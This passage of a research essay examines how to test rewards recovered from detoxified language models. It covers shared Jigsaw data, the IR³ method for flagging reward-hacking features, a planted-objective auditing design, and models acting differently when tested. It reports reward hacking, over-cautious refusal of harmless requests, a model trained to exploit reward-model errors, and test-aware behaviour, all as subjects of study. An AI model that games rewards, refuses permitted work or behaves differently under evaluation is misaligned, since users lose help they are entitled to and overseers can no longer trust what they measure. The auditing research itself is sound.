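The test comments and the classifiers' training data in these studies both come from Jigsaw. Patel and Bou used s-nlp's *Toxicity Classification Model*, which, according to its model card, was trained on the English parts of Jigsaw's 2018, 2019 and 2020 data sets, about 2 million examples in all. Hanu's *Detoxify* lists competitions from the same three years as the source of its models. Patel and colleagues used Detoxify to sort toxic comments by type and took their human-labelled test comments from Jigsaw's 2018 data.

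They call these comments held-out, which is true of the recovery step because the recovered reward was learned from text written by language models. The comments may not be held out from the classifier that supplied the training reward, which was trained on the same collection and possibly on some of the same comments. The model card doesn't identify the individual comments used in training, so any overlap is unconfirmed.

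Even without any overlap, the shared source weakens the test. The classifier has learned how Jigsaw's raters label comments, so it probably agrees with them more often here than it would with other people on other text. That leaves fewer texts where the two disagree, which are needed to show which standard a recovered reward follows. The raters' mistakes are a more serious problem. If they took harmless dialect for abuse, the classifier learned to do the same, and a recovered reward with that bias would be scored as correct because the test labels contain the same error.

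Checking the results with Detoxify adds little independent evidence, because its models were also trained on Jigsaw's labels. New labels from different raters would be a better check.

Researchers could still use the comments for a simple first version of the missing test. On the test set of the first Jigsaw competition, s-nlp reports an AUROC of 0.98 but an F1 of only 0.76, which means the classifier makes about 63 errors for every 100 toxic comments it correctly catches. Researchers could separate the comments on which the classifier agrees with the human label from those on which it doesn't, and report a recovered reward's results for each group. New raters would first have to review the disputed comments, since some of the original labels are probably wrong. Patel and colleagues' disagreement analysis instead compares two recovery methods, so it can't show whether either reproduced the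 classifier's errors.

A test based on data from Jigsaw's 2019 competition could understate the training classifier's bias, even though the data seem especially suitable. They include labels for mentions of religion, race, sexuality and other identities, and Hanu describes the competition's goal as recognising toxicity while reducing unintended bias around such mentions. But the classifier also learned from these data, so it may handle them better than new sentences about the same groups.

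### Splitting a reward into features

A disputed-text test can show that a recovered reward contains a mistake, but not which part of the reward causes it. *IR³* proposes a three-step method for finding that part.

1. Recover the reward by training a network to tell the trained model's responses from the baseline's.
2. Split it into features. The network's last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of its activations. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses those activations as a few active features, which turns the reward into a sum of separate contributions.
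3. Flag suspicious features. Using known examples of reward hacking, the method looks for features that contribute unusually large amounts of reward.

In symbols, the reward for a text is

R = ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + c

where fᵢ is how active feature i is and ωᵢ is its fixed weight. The method averages ωᵢfᵢ over the hacked examples to get H̄ᵢ and compares it with the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of the same quantity over a broad set of texts:

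Hᵢ = (H̄ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

It flags a feature if H̄ᵢ is positive and Hᵢ is above 2. The autoencoder's training also penalises errors that would change the reward, so that the split keeps the information that affects the score.

*IR³* tested the recovery step with five known reward models on Llama-2-7B. Its introduction claims a correlation of at least 0.89 with the original reward in every configuration, but the rank correlations in its results table range from 0.81 to 0.89. The recovered and original rewards agreed well on the highest-scoring responses, where reward hacking is most likely, with an overlap of 89% to 93% between their top tenths.

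The table below shows how well three scores separated hacked responses from others, measured by AUROC.

| Case | Proxy reward alone | Simple rule for the case | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding answers to make them longer | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing too cautiously | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The introduction compares the method's scores of 0.86 to 0.91 with a range of 0.58 to 0.79 for thresholds on the proxy reward, but that range also includes the simple rules. The proxy alone scored 0.68 to 0.72. The method's advantage is large in the synthetic and refusal cases, but for padded answers a simple rule came within 0.09 of it. The abstract also claims precision above 90%. Precision may have passed that level at some cut-offs, but its average across all levels of recall, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve,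 was only 0.78 to 0.84.

Of the cases tested, over-cautious refusal is the most similar to detoxification. The method flagged 19 features, which were standard refusal phrases, hedging, and appeals to safety. After further training that penalised these features, the model refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and 91.2% of harmful ones, up slightly from 89.8%.

The method needs about 100 to 500 known hacked examples, and *IR³* acknowledges that this limits its use against unexpected kinds of hacking. These examples define the target in advance, although the paper says elsewhere that it found the features "without being told what to look for". If most of the hacked examples come from conversations about weapons, features for weapons will stand out along with features for refusal. The paper's significance test doesn't guard against this difference in topic, only against chance differences.

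### Why toxicity would need a different test

*IR³* did not test toxicity, and its rule for flagging features suits padding and refusal better, because a padded answer earns reward for added content, such as a needless caveat, while a detoxified model can keep its reward by leaving content out.

Suppose a recovered reward contains a feature for the word "gay" with a weight of −0.9, and the feature is fully active in 1% of texts and inactive in the rest. Its average contribution is −0.009, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It contributes nothing in texts that avoid the subject, so Hᵢ is only about 0.1 there. Feature activations are never negative, so a feature with a negative weight can't have a positive H̄ᵢ, and the rule can't flag it whichever hacked examples are chosen.

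Reversing the rule should solve this problem. Researchers could supply harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags, instead of hacked responses, and look for features whose contributions are unusually negative. In harmless sentences that mention gay people, the example feature contributes −0.9, which gives an Hᵢ of about −10. The features for real insults should be mostly inactive in those sentences, so they would not stand out. Researchers could then use the disputed texts both to detect the mistake and to help locate it within the reward.

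Polite contempt is harder to trace this way because no feature lowers the reward when it should, so there may be nothing to flag. Researchers would have to notice that toxic and harmless texts get the same score and then check whether the features distinguish these texts. If the features don't, changing the weights ωᵢ can't correct the reward.

### Planting a known objective

Detoxification researchers know the training reward, but they don't know for certain which objective the model learned from it. They can get closer to a known answer by training a model towards a particular objective and hiding that objective from the auditors.

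In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model about errors in the reward models used for RLHF, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit errors that this training had not rewarded, which was evidence that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective. The team that failed could only query the model, while the others also had its weights and training data.

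The same design would work for toxicity on a small scale. Researchers could train three copies of a baseline model: one with a penalty for insults, one with a penalty for any mention of a minority group, and one with a penalty for swearwords. An auditor would get the three models in random order and try to match each to its objective using the recovered rewards. An auditor who guessed would get all three right one time in six, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with new training runs. They should also train several models on each objective, to check that the recovered rewards differ more between objectives than between runs with the same objective.

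If the training prompts don't separate insults from mentions of groups, the first two models might learn the same behaviour, and even a perfect auditor could not tell them apart. The researchers should confirm with separate prompts that each model learned its planted objective. A successful test would show that the method can distinguish these particular objectives. Objectives that arise by accident may be mixed or less consistent, which would make them harder to find.

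### Behaviour outside the sample

Evidence from a model's outputs covers only the kinds of prompts that researchers try. If a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen prompts about minority groups without a failure, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.3%, but the rate could be higher for prompts in another dialect or for much longer conversations. Patel and colleagues, who collected their pairs only from high-toxicity prompts, acknowledge that the recovered reward may not reflect the model's broader preferences. Including disputed texts makes the test broader, but it still covers only the classifier errors that someone thought to include.

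Frontier models often suspect that they are being tested, which the small models in these experiments probably don't. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a wider weakening of the properties that let people monitor AI systems. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a reward recovered from its test outputs may describe only how it behaves when tested.
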